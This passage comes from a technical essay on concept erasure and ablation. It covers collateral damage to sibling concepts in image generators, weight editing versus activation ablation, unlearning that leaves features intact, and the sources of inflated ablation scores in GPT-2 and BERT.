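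Goldfish and guppies are siblings. After Amara and colleagues erased "goldfish", the classifier recognised guppies in 15% to 39% of the pictures, down from 65%. They also tried specifying related concepts to preserve. When they erased "cat" and specified that tigers and panthers should be preserved, the pictures of those animals improved, but cats gradually reappeared.

*You Can't Have It Both Ways* links such damage to overlap inside the generator. It defines $\kappa$ as the share of a concept's region in activation space that also belongs to other concepts. Its lower bound on the damage is

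$$\gamma \;\ge\; \frac{\kappa\,(1 - \varepsilon)}{L}$$

where $\gamma$ is the average change in the activations for other concepts, $\varepsilon$ is the highest remaining chance of producing the erased one, and $L$ limits how quickly the pictures can change with the activations. The estimated overlap was 0.27 for "castle", 0.77 for "cat", 0.81 for "horse", 0.82 for "bear" and 0.89 for "dog". With the most thorough weight-editing method, accuracy on related concepts fell to 32% of its original level for "castle", 28% for "cat", 15% for "horse", 14% for "bear" and 2% for "dog".

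The trend fits the theory, but these figures combine the loss of special cases of the erased concept with the loss of its siblings. By most standards, completely erasing "dog" should also remove special cases such as "labrador" and "puppy", whereas losing the sibling concept "donkey" after erasing "horse" is collateral damage. A fairer test for nested concepts would report the two kinds of loss separately.

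### Erasing one breed of dog

Bui, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, erased a narrow concept, "English springer" (a breed of spaniel), by making the generator treat its name as an empty prompt. The generator stopped producing recognisable English springers, but it also got worse at drawing Clumber spaniels, English setters, Blenheim spaniels and Border collies. Its drawings of vehicles, musical instruments and other unrelated objects mostly stayed the same. The exceptions were oboes and bell cotes (small structures that hold church bells), which it had drawn recognisably only about 60% of the time before the erasure.

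The researchers repeated this for 25 concepts and found that erasing one concept could harm a second more than erasing the second harmed the first. The correlation floor on complete erasure can't explain this asymmetry by itself, because the correlation between two features is the same in both directions. The asymmetry may be partly because the generator draws some concepts less reliably than others, as with the oboes.

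The choice of replacement for the erased name also mattered. Redirecting "English springer" to "Clumber spaniel" preserved other concepts better than redirecting it to "dog", an unrelated object or an empty prompt. Only a synonym did less damage, but it failed to erase the breed. This fits the earlier argument for swapping siblings. But Bui and colleagues tested other breeds and did not test whether the generator could still draw a dog when the prompt named no breed, so their results show spillover between siblings but are only indirect evidence of damage to the broad concept.

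### Editing weights is different from ablating activations

Most of these erasures retrain or edit a network's weights, which ablation leaves unchanged. A weight edit can alter many computations, including some unrelated to the target. It can also stop a network from producing something without removing the information. Gao, Unal and colleagues (2026), in *An Illusion of Unlearning?*, found that unlearning methods that seem to work often leave the internal features in place and only break their connection to the final classifier. This may be why a little further training can restore erased concepts.

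The damage after a weight edit is a poor estimate of how much an ablation would inflate a score, because training that preserves other concepts could reduce the damage and an imprecise update could increase it.

Some methods in *You Can't Have It Both Ways* leave the weights unchanged, including one that ablates sparse-autoencoder latents while the generator runs. When a prompt named the erased concept, that concept was missing from 78% of the pictures on average, and accuracy on related concepts fell to 59% of its original level. The drop in accuracy varied widely across the four concepts tested. Spillover can therefore also occur without weight edits, but this experiment didn't separate broad concepts from siblings either.

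### How much each source can explain

The sources of damage overlap, so their shares don't have to add up to 100%. For instance, if "verb" and "past tense" share a direction, deleting it loses information about "verb", and that damage counts as both lost information and shared structure.

The replacement value explains most of the score for a typical component in GPT-2, at least under zero or mean ablation. It probably explains less of the scores from careful concept erasure. LEACE keeps the overall average, and the random controls suggest that a general reaction to edited activations can't account for the 4 to 23 points LEACE measured in BERT. But random directions don't test whether the values left along the erased directions are misleading. An experimenter could test this by adding one vector to every erased representation and tuning that vector to reduce the model's loss. The class means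 would stay equal, so the feature would still be linearly guarded.

The only estimate for shared structure comes from unlearning. If separating biology from other subjects cuts the damage by a factor of 4, sharing accounts for about three quarters of the original damage; if the factor is 1.3, it accounts for about a quarter. These shares could be too high if the special training helped in other ways, or too low because some sharing remained. They also don't carry over directly to nested features. In the worked example, "verb" and "past tense" lie at right angles and share nothing, yet complete linear erasure of the narrow feature still moves "sang" towards "song".

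Lost information explains the damage that a better constant can't repair. That was none of the damage when the ablation removed one direction in the worked example, and all 50 points when it removed every fine label. BERT's fine tags are closer to the second case, because the experimenters erased the whole set and the fine tags largely determine the coarse ones. Losing the coarse tags is therefore the most likely source of inflation in the 23 points measured with LEACE for the fine tags.
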